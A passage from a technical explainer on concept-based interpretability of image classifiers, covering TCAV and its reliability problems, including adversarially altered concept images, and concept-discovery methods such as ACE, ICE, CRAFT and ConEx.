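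Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites the standard example, a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Network Dissection keeps only the highest-scoring label, so it would leave out one of the two. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has units by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

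### The 2026 case for single units

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to popularise the original examples, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread much of this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car unit detects a V shape found in both cats and cars. If so, the unit responds to a single feature, and it was hard to explain because researchers lacked the right word for that feature.

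The evidence from image models comes from Inception v1 and retrained versions of it. Almost none of the units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99 to 100% of them were after changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions used broader categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports.

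The rest of the evidence comes from language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another model and found that most units had a single or clearly dominant function, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

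In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) looked at both what activates a unit in a language model and what the unit adds to the model's output. One unit was active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but in both cases it added the word "John". Units contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN all label a unit by its inputs, so they could make a unit like this look less coherent than it is. These findings would need to be tested separately in image models.

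The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many units 23 open language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. So even if every unit has a clear label, explaining one prediction may require very many units.

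## How can we test whether a network uses a concept we choose?

A user can start with one concept, such as stripes, and test whether it affects a particular answer, such as "zebra", instead of labelling every unit. The standard method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), from Kim and colleagues. The user defines the concept with example images, so it doesn't have to be one of the network's classes. TCAV finds a direction for the concept in one layer, then measures whether moving the activations in that direction raises the class score.

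### From example images to a direction

The user collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 concept images from a search engine were enough. A program runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer and records that layer's activations. For a convolutional layer, the program joins the vectors from all positions into one, so a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position gives a vector of 100,352 numbers.

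A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the concept images. In the earlier two-unit example, a striped patch produced activations of 3 and 3, a wheel 4 and 0, and grass 0 and 4. The line A + B = 5 separates the stripes from the other two, so the CAV is (0.71, 0.71).

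To check what a CAV has captured, a user can sort other images by their cosine similarity to it. Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three showed pinstripes, which suggests that the vector partly represented suits or ties.

### From a direction to a score

For an image x, let f(x) be the activations in the chosen layer and *h* the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra logit. The sensitivity of the logit to the concept is its directional derivative along the CAV, *v*:

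S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit changes with each unit, and the dot product adds up these rates using the CAV's weights. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of zebra images with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra images)

The table applies both formulas to five zebra images, with the CAV (0.71, 0.71).

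| Zebra image | Gradient for unit A | Gradient for unit B | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1 | −2 | −0.7 |

Four of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 0.8. The score depends only on the signs, so image 4 counts as much as image 1, and 0.8 does not mean that stripes account for 80% of the zebra logit. The gradients differ between images because the later layers are not linear. On ResNet-50's pooled vector, where only a weighted sum remains, every image has the same gradient, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1.

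Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and test whether the average score differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation / √runs)

Ten runs with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give t = 9.5, which is far beyond chance. But 500 runs with the same standard deviation and an average of only 0.52 give t = 4.5, which is also significant, so a concept can pass the test without being important. The test also can't detect badly chosen concept images, because every run uses the same ones.

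### The original evidence

On two widely used ImageNet networks, TCAV gave high scores to "red" for fire engines and "stripes" for zebras, and it linked "female" to aprons. These results are plausible, but nobody knew in advance which concepts the networks used.

Kim and colleagues therefore returned to their networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They already knew roughly how much each network relied on the object. They learned one CAV from images of the object and another from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the object than on the caption, and the object had the higher TCAV score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the object as the captions became less reliable, and the object's TCAV score rose too.

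The people who misread these networks' heatmaps never saw TCAV scores, so that study doesn't show that they would have done better with TCAV.

The medical test used a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) using photographs of the retina. For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade also had a high score. This was consistent with a known error, as the network often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. TCAV suggested a cause for the error, but nobody confirmed it by changing the model.

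### A network can encode a concept without using it

The classifier's accuracy on new images shows whether a layer encodes the concept, and the derivative shows whether the output is sensitive to it. Kim and colleagues found that classifiers for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects improved in later layers.

Suppose stripes raise unit A, grass raises unit B, and the zebra logit is 3A. A classifier can detect grass perfectly from unit B, so the layer encodes grass. The CAV for grass is (0, 1) and the logit's gradient is (3, 0), so the logit's derivative along the CAV is zero and more grass would leave the logit unchanged.

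A positive derivative describes the effect of a tiny hypothetical change, so it also doesn't show whether the concept is present in the photograph or how much the concept contributed to the answer.

### Scores that flip near zero

In practice, the CAV for grass will never be exactly (0, 1), and a tiny difference in the CAV can reverse the conclusion. One set of random images may give (0.01, 1), which makes every derivative 0.03 and the TCAV score 1. Another may give (−0.01, 1), which makes every derivative −0.03 and the score 0.

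Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved under mild assumptions that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The variance of the derivative falls at the same rate, but that of the TCAV score may not fall at all where the true derivative is zero. If the estimated derivative is normally distributed around a true value μ with variance σ²/N, then

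P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. When μ is positive, this probability approaches 1 as N grows. When μ is zero, it stays at 0.5, whether N is a hundred or a million. Averaging the scores of *s* separate CAVs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s, but with a fixed supply of images each CAV then has fewer to learn from.

α-TCAV, from Schnoor and colleagues, learns one CAV from all the images and replaces the yes-or-no count with a smooth function:

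α-TCAV = average over the class's images of Φ(κ S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of an image's derivative across repeated estimates of the CAV, and κ sets how steep the function is. With κ = 1, an image with a derivative of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes Φ(0.2), or 0.58, instead of 1. With the same standard deviation, a derivative of −0.02 contributes 0.42 instead of 0, and a derivative of 0.3 still contributes almost 1. Under the normal model, if no value of the true derivative is favored in advance, each contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive. Setting κ to 1/√(s − 1) instead gives the same expected score as averaging *s* CAVs, with no more variance.

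The table applies Schnoor and colleagues' formulas to a single image whose true derivative is zero.

| Method | Standard deviation of the score over repeated analyses |
|---|---|
| TCAV with one CAV | 0.50 |
| TCAV averaged over five CAVs | 0.22 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.29 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 (matches five CAVs) | 0.18 |

None of these figures depends on the number of images, so the smooth score makes the swings smaller, but more data doesn't remove them for a neutral concept. The derivative does settle at zero, so it helps to report its size alongside the score.

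Schnoor and colleagues also tested the methods on bird photographs, with ten visual attributes and ten classes. The version matched to five CAVs had the lowest variance and ordinary TCAV the highest, but the ranking of concepts barely changed. The choice of comparison images made a larger difference. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV learned from all the birds together partly reflected species. Comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species gave noticeably different scores for some concepts.

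### When the classifier points the wrong way

A classifier is trained only to separate two sets of images, and the direction that separates them best may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes the difference to distractors, which are variations in the activations that are unrelated to the concept.

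Suppose stripes add 1 to unit A, while brightness raises units A and B equally. Three plain images have activations of (0, 0), (2, 2) and (4, 4), and their striped versions have (1, 0), (3, 2) and (5, 4). A classifier can cancel out brightness by subtracting B from A. The result is 0 for every plain image and 1 for every striped one, which separates the two groups perfectly, and the CAV is (0.71, −0.71).

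Now suppose the zebra logit is A + 2B. Adding stripes to any of these images raises the logit by 1. But the derivative along the CAV is 0.71 − 1.41, or about −0.7, so the TCAV score is 0 and stripes appear to lower the logit.

The remedy is to subtract the average activations of the images without the concept from the average of those with it. In the example, this gives (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), which is what stripes add. The derivative along this direction is 1 for every image, so the TCAV score is also 1. Pahde and colleagues call this direction a PatternCAV. It is better than the classifier's direction for measuring the effect of stripes but worse for detecting them, because it depends only on unit A. That unit takes the values 0, 2 and 4 for plain images and 1, 3 and 5 for striped ones, so no threshold separates the two groups.

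Pahde and colleagues compared the concept directions given by a classifier and by the difference of means. They used pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with and without a timestamp. The difference between the paired activations gave the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three sets of controlled images, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the classifier's direction was, although the classifier separated the images better.

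The difference of means, however, includes any other way the two sets of images differ on average. If the striped images were also brighter on average, at (3, 2), (5, 4) and (7, 6), the difference would be (3, 2), which is mostly brightness. The classifier would still give (0.71, −0.71). The difference of means therefore needs comparison images that resemble the concept images in every other respect, as in the within-species comparison of birds.

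Taking the difference of means is also much faster than training a classifier. *FastCAV* (2025) subtracts the average of all the images, with and without the concept, from the average of the concept images. This gives a shorter vector in the same direction as the PatternCAV, so their TCAV scores are identical. Wenkmann and Garreau cite an average speed-up of 46 times over the usual classifier. *ConEx* (2026), a method that draws heatmaps for concepts, also uses the difference of means because small disturbances affect it less.

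### Layers that disagree

A TCAV score describes one layer of a network, and another layer may lead to a different conclusion. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that stripes raised the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer of ResNet-50 but not in earlier layers. The classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested, so poor detection does not explain the difference.

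Nicolson and colleagues measured how often this happens using a score that is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of the result for random CAVs and 0 when they split evenly. The score averaged 0.87 over 16 concepts and 6 ImageNet classes. Only 2% of the scores showed an even split, but 14% were 0.5 or lower, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest in those cases. They also proved that two CAVs in different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers has an unusual mathematical form. They suggest that CAVs in different layers capture different aspects of a concept.

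They advise testing several layers. The conclusion is more reliable when the layers agree, but the method provides no way to decide which layer to believe when they disagree. *E-TCAV* (2026) also treats disagreement between layers as a weakness of TCAV, and uses the agreement that does exist to approximate the scores with less computation.

### Concepts that overlap

A CAV can represent more than its label. To study this, Nicolson and colleagues generated images of small shapes whose colours and textures they could control. In one version, triangles could be any colour, but no other shape was red. They trained a network to recognise striped triangles, a task where only texture and shape matter. TCAV still gave red a high score, along with stripes and triangles. In a version where colours and shapes varied independently, red no longer had a high score.

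The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably didn't use red. But a network could use red as extra evidence for a triangle and still recognise triangles of other colours. TCAV can't distinguish these possibilities when the two CAVs point in similar directions. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a more general form of this problem, in which a concept's score includes contributions from other concepts that tend to occur with it.

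A user can check the CAVs by computing the cosine similarity between every pair and seeing whether the pattern makes sense. For instance, the CAV for red should not resemble the CAV for triangles, and the CAVs for opposite concepts should not resemble each other. A user can also follow Kim and colleagues and train a relative CAV, replacing the random images with images of related concepts. A CAV for stripes trained against dots and meshes reflects what distinguishes stripes from other textures, not just what distinguishes textures from ordinary photographs.

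### Concepts tied to a position

When a CAV has separate weights for every position in a convolutional layer, it can represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Nicolson and colleagues show this by computing the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position. If the lengths are large on one side and near zero on the other, mainly the first side contributes to the derivative.

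A CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the images, which can be useful when position matters. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while the scores of CAVs for the same concepts on the right often did not differ from chance. When position should not matter, flipping some of the concept images can reduce the position bias. Another approach is to average the activations over all positions before computing the CAV.

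Nicolson and colleagues then applied all three checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers trained to separate medical signs from random images were only 50 to 65% accurate. Replacing the random images with lesions that lacked the sign raised accuracy to between 60 and 75%. But the CAV for regular blood vessels was then most similar to the one for irregular vessels, probably because both used the same comparison images.

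They concluded that neither set of medical CAVs gave meaningful scores. Yet many of the scores agreed across layers, and irregular signs scored highly for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. Agreement with medical knowledge is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents the right concept, and the same caution applies to the grade 4 result for diabetic retinopathy.

### Making corgis matter for honeycombs

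Altering only the concept images can change a TCAV result, even when the network and the images it classifies stay the same. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed the pixels of corgi photographs, by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, to bring their activations closer to the average for pictures with a honeycomb texture. A CAV learned from these photographs still had the label "corgi" but pointed towards honeycomb texture, so corgis appeared to be important for the class "honeycomb".

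The same approach can hide a concept that matters. For this test, Brown and Kvinge used the average derivative instead of the share of derivatives that were positive. In one layer of InceptionV1, changes to the striped images reduced the average for "zebra" from 0.69 to 0.29. Images altered for this network also reduced the measured importance of stripes in most of the tested layers of two other networks, including a vision transformer, so an attacker doesn't need access to the network being examined.

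An attack requires access to the concept images, but random noise also shifted the results. In another layer, the noise reduced the average for stripes from 0.90 to 0.62. Brown and Kvinge call for better security around the explanation process, since many analyses may reuse one small set of images. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite a method that makes CAVs more stable by adding small adversarial changes to the concept images during training. Neither precaution helps if the original images represent the concept poorly.

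### Which images define the concept?

Two collections of images that nobody has tampered with can also produce very different CAVs for the same concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared CAVs for 32 concepts learned from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Both sets of CAVs detected their concepts well, ranking an image with the concept above one without it about 92% of the time for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 0 means that the directions are at right angles.

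The collections differ in what surrounds each concept and how often it occurs. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A classifier can separate the images by these surroundings, so high accuracy doesn't show that two CAVs represent the same thing. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

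Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks could use some of these concepts. An explanation such as "bedroom, because there is a bed" assumes that the network can recognise the bed at least as easily as the bedroom. They trained linear classifiers on a network's activations to detect the concepts in Broden, the probe dataset of Network Dissection, and measured average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For a dataset of bird images, the median was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species.

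In one explanation from another method, all five main concepts for "bathroom" were harder to detect than bathrooms themselves. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, compared with 39.9% for toilets, the easiest of the five concepts to detect, and 11.1% for bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

This rule may be too strict, because a network can combine several weak clues to reach a reliable answer. It might recognise a bathroom from weak evidence for a bathtub, tiles and a mirror. Even so, a concept that a classifier can barely find in the activations doesn't have a well-defined direction, so its TCAV score would be hard to interpret.

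### Can an image generator supply the examples?

Collecting concept images takes time, but a text-to-image model can produce hundreds from a short prompt. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compares CAVs from generated images with CAVs from real photographs in four image classifiers. The comparison covers 41 concepts and three generators, with 200 images per concept from each generator.

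The average cosine similarity was between 0.54 and 0.59, depending on the generator, but individual concepts varied widely. For cloisters, it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 but 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. For cast iron, it was at or below about 0.3 with all three generators. The generated images of a concept resembled one another more than real ones did, so even small samples produced very similar CAVs. That stability can be misleading because it comes from the images' lack of variety.

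Astolfi and colleagues then used an image editor to remove each concept, such as the grass around a golf ball, from photographs of a related class. They measured importance with Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that estimates how much a concept contributes to the class score. Removing the concept reduced its importance by 0.031 on average with CAVs from real photographs, but only by 0.013 to 0.016 with CAVs from generated images. The editing seems to have removed relevant information, because the probability of the class tended to drop more when the concept's importance dropped more.

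The real photographs are an imperfect standard because CAVs from two real collections can differ considerably. Still, the classifiers responded less to removal with generated images, which suggests that these images capture less of what the classifiers use. Generated images may be good enough for a first look at many concepts, with real photographs reserved for the concepts that seem to matter.

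## How can concepts be found without labelling them first?

TCAV can only test concepts for which someone has collected images. Discovery methods start from the network's activations instead and look for directions that many images or patches share. A person then looks at the image regions with the most of each direction and tries to name it. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the main methods all solve versions of one equation:

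A ≈ UVᵀ

A is a table of activations with one row per image or patch and one column per unit. Each column of V is a concept direction. Each row of U lists one patch's concept strengths, the amounts of each direction needed to rebuild its activation vector. The program chooses U and V to minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖², the sum of the squared errors over the whole table.

### One equation, three constraints

K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) are all ways to solve this equation, and they differ only in the constraints they place on U and V. Researchers used k-means to build the visual vocabularies of the 2000s.

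| Method | Constraint | What it means for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | It belongs to exactly one concept |
| PCA | The directions have length 1 and are at right angles | It can contain a positive or negative amount of every concept |
| NMF | U and V contain no negative numbers | It is a sum of concepts, with nothing subtracted |

The last constraint tends to produce recognisable parts. Suppose, for example, that a layer has three units and the program must describe three patches with two concepts.

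| Patch | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stripes and grass | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PCA finds directions proportional to (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Their sum is the stripes patch, their difference is the grass patch, and twice the first is the mixed patch. The two directions reconstruct all three patches with zero error, but neither represents stripes or grass.

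NMF cannot use these directions because it cannot subtract one contribution to cancel another. The stripes patch has a zero on unit C, so any direction that helps to build it must also have a zero there. Likewise, any direction that helps to build the grass patch must have a zero on unit A. With two directions, the only exact solution is (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), apart from changes of scale. The mixed patch then has a strength of 1 for each direction.

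K-means with two clusters has to put the mixed patch with either the stripes or the grass. If it joins the stripes, their shared centre is (2, 1.5, 1), which matches neither patch. A third cluster would remove the error, but "stripes and grass" would then be a concept with no connection to the other two.

NMF succeeds here because two of the patches each show only one concept. If stripes and grass always occurred together, several pairs of non-negative directions could fit the patches exactly. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes a general form of this problem, in which many dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so we can't use the reconstruction error to tell which one is meaningful.

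Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on ten ImageNet classes. The table shows the results for the last layer of ResNet-50.

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the size of the activations | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of concept strengths that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the directions between subsets of the images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

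NMF was almost as accurate as PCA and nearly as stable as k-means. PCA has another disadvantage for explaining a single class. It looks for directions in which the images vary, so if every photograph of a dog shows the head, PCA may miss it. The methods are also closely related, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that NMF becomes equivalent to k-means if its directions must also be at right angles to each other.

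### Clustering pieces of images

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which finds concepts by clustering pieces of images from one class. They used 50 images per class and divided each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments of similar colour. The large segments can capture whole objects and the small ones textures. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the space around it with a constant value, and records the activations in one layer. It then groups the segments by their activations using k-means and discards those far from their cluster's centre. TCAV scores each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept images.

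For police vans, the important concepts included the tyres and the police logo, while asphalt was unimportant. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 basketball training images and found a jersey in 48.

They then tested the scores on 1,000 images from 100 classes. When the network saw only the segments from the five most important concepts, it reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those segments made it misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. In another test, they pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random places on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, which fits Brendel and Bethge's finding that local features can be enough to classify an image, regardless of their arrangement.

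Later methods try to remove two weaknesses of ACE. First, ACE fills the area around each segment with a constant value, which creates artificial edges that can affect the segment's activations. Second, it discards outliers and assigns each remaining segment to a single cluster, so researchers can't work back from the clusters to the network's output to see how much information is missing.

### Dividing the class score among concepts

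*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, which avoids both problems by applying NMF to whole images. In ResNet-50, each image adds 49 rows to the table A, one for each position in the last convolutional layer. A concept's strengths at those 49 positions form a heatmap. To illustrate a concept, ICE picks the images with the highest average strength for that concept and highlights the regions where the concept is strongest.

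Since the network then only averages the positions and takes a weighted sum, the class score splits exactly:

logit = Σₖ ūₖ (vₖ · w) + r + b

Here ūₖ is the average strength of concept *k* in the image, vₖ is its direction, *w* holds the class weights, and *r* is the contribution of whatever the concepts do not reconstruct. Suppose an image consists of the three patches above and the zebra weights are (2, 0, 0.5). The stripes direction then has a weight of 4 and the grass direction a weight of 1. Each concept has an average strength of 2/3, so stripes contribute 2.67, grass contributes 0.67, and *r* is zero.

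In real images, *r* is nonzero but can be measured. Zhang and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and for each of 200 bird species. With 30 or more concepts per class, replacing the activations with their NMF approximation reduced accuracy by 2 to 5%. PCA reduced it slightly less and clustering reduced it the most, but people could match NMF's concepts to images much more reliably than PCA's.

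The exact split works only at the last layer. Earlier in the network, a concept's effect on the score varies between images, so ICE has to average the score's derivatives with respect to that concept.

### Splitting concepts at earlier layers

CRAFT also uses NMF, but on crops of images. Fel and colleagues select the images that the network assigns to a class, whatever their true label, to include its mistakes. They resize the crops to the input size instead of using ACE's artificial filling, since many networks are already trained on crops. They then average each crop's activations over all positions. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and finds the non-negative strengths that best rebuild the image's activations.

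ICE uses the same directions at every position in an image, so its algorithm does not support Fel and colleagues' argument that crops are needed because ICE treats grass at the top and grass at the bottom as separate concepts. A clearer difference is that the network processes each crop on its own, while the vector at one position in ICE can also depend on the rest of the image.

Late layers tend to merge different features of a class, because the final layer only has to separate the classes. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into several narrower ones. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted the original concept or the narrower one better. The participants chose the narrower one about 75% of the time.

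To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies each concept strength by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score Y. It repeats this many times and computes the total Sobol index of each concept:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except i)] / Var(Y)

A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the score's variance that would remain, on average, if the multipliers of all the other concepts were fixed. For a patch with strengths of 1 for stripes and grass, the weights above make the zebra logit 4m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are their multipliers. Variance grows with the square of a weight, so the indices are 16/17 (0.94) for stripes and 1/17 (0.06) for grass. TCAV would give both concepts a score of 1, because both raise the logit. However, a Sobol index is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

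CRAFT can also draw a heatmap for each concept. Methods such as Grad-CAM require a measure of how a concept's strength responds to small changes in the activations, but CRAFT finds that strength through a search rather than a formula. Fel and colleagues therefore calculate the response from the conditions that any solution of the search must satisfy. For the class "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

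Fel, Boutin and colleagues later computed concept importance for single images and grouped the images of a class by their most important concept. Peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of lemon images. Where the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the network classified only 40% of the images correctly. Peel texture also explained why the network had classified an orange as a lemon.

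### Concepts with more than one direction

A single direction may be too narrow to represent a concept that takes several forms. Suppose patches with vertical stripes produce activations of (3, 0, 0) and patches with horizontal stripes produce (0, 3, 0). The direction halfway between them gives each patch a score of only about 2.1. If the concept is instead represented by the plane containing both vectors, a patch's score can be the length of its projection onto that plane, which is 3 in both cases.

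*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) defines each concept as a subspace, such as a plane. It clusters activation vectors, then applies PCA within each cluster. The main directions in each cluster form the basis of one concept. One map shows where the concept is strong in an image, and another shows how much the concept contributes to the class score. According to Kumar and Ahuja, subspaces describe more of a network's behaviour with fewer concepts.

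The disadvantage is that two patches can contain a lot of the same concept without looking alike. Kumar and Ahuja report that HU-MCD, a 2025 version of MCD, was a response to problems with MCD's interpretability. It uses Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects and parts, to divide the images into more recognisable pieces. Its test removes these pieces in order of importance and measures how much accuracy falls. The test simulates running the network on an irregularly shaped image instead of filling the gaps with grey.

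### Starting from words

Two methods from 2026 use a language model to propose named concepts first, so nobody has to label images. *ConEx* prompts GPT-4o for visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model then searches the class's images for each attribute. ConEx keeps an attribute if the segmentation model detects it in at least 15% of the images and the masks overlap the object sufficiently. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

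ConEx learns a CAV for each attribute from 100 segments that show it and 100 that show other attributes. To avoid ACE's filling, it passes the whole image and the segment's mask through the network together. At every layer, it keeps only activations from inside the mask. The CAV is the difference between the two sets' average activations.

To map a concept in a new image, ConEx averages the CAV over all positions, which leaves one weight per unit. It then computes the weighted sum of the units at each position to form a map. It multiplies this map by a second one, from a standard heatmap method, that shows how much each position contributed to the class score. A region is therefore highlighted only if it shows the concept and affects the class score.

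Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, who developed ConEx, tested its combined map of all concepts by revealing pixels in order of importance. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the map scored 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the best of eight ordinary heatmap methods. They also asked 58 people to match a highlighted concept to one of five sets of examples. People matched correctly 72% of the time with ConEx, 58% with ACE and 34% with MCD, but this study covered only five classes.

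A third test measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and new segments of its concept. ConEx averaged 0.68, MCD 0.56, ACE 0.53 and ICE 0.49. This comparison gives ConEx an advantage, because the test segments came from the same segmentation and masking procedure as ConEx's training segments.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) describes language-anchored decomposition, which returns to the equation A ≈ UVᵀ but fixes U in advance. For each class, a language model proposes 25 phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. The program draws a small red circle at each position in the image in turn and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked image matches each phrase. These scores become the concept strengths U. The program then searches only for the non-negative directions V that best rebuild the classifier's activations A from U. To explain a new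 image, it keeps V fixed and solves for the strengths without CLIP.

Akash and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet-34. The insertion score is high if adding the most important concepts restores the prediction, and the deletion score is high if removing them destroys it. FACE is a variant of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) that also penalises changes in the classifier's predictions.

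| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same with learned strengths instead of words | 0.942 | 0.507 |

The last row shows that fixing the strengths changes which directions the program finds and that the classifier relies more on the anchored directions, but it doesn't show that the names are right. If the classifier relies on a property missing from the list, the program will partly assign that property to phrases that tend to match in the same places. A test with deliberately wrong phrases would show how much the words contribute.

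Results on medical images were mixed. The method had the best deletion score on photographs of the retina, at 0.954. It also had the best score on skin lesions, but that score was only 0.418. Its concepts there mostly marked the edge of the lesion and the surrounding skin, while dermatologists give more weight to the pattern inside the lesion.

### Choices that change the result

These methods are only partly automatic, because an analyst still chooses the layer, the number of concepts and the size of the image pieces. For ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers of Inception-V3 and chose a late one, because earlier layers group segments by colour and texture and later ones by object. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses an earlier layer by default, with 10 clusters per class, and lets the user change both. ACE and ConceptExplainer can therefore produce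 different concepts for the same network and class.

The last layer of a convolutional network is a good choice for finding concepts because contributions to the class score are exact there. Fel, Boutin and colleagues also found that it generally scored better on their quality measures. When a concept is unclear, CRAFT returns to earlier layers.

Using more concepts usually reconstructs the activations more accurately but gives people more to read. With language-anchored decomposition, raising the number of concepts per class from 10 to 50 increased the deletion score from 0.860 to 0.953, and going to 100 added almost nothing. The number also affects the concepts themselves. PCA keeps its existing directions when the analyst adds another, while NMF recomputes all of them, so "wheel" in an NMF list of ten may have no exact counterpart in a list of fifteen. Kumar and Ahuja say that earlier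 work set the number of concepts arbitrarily.

The size of the image pieces limits what a concept can show. A crop smaller than a wheel can show a spoke or a tyre, but not the whole wheel. ACE therefore uses three segment sizes. In language-anchored decomposition, a 14 by 14 grid gives more detailed maps than a 7 by 7 grid but takes about 3.4 times as long.

ConEx replaces some of these choices with thresholds for accepting attributes. Requiring 40% instead of 15% occurrence and 20% overlap reduced the list to 1,022 concepts, and loosening the limits to 5% and 10% expanded it to 5,835. Either change lowered the score for revealing pixels to about 57, presumably because the strict list left out useful concepts and the loose one included unreliable ones.

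### Why each class gets its own dictionary

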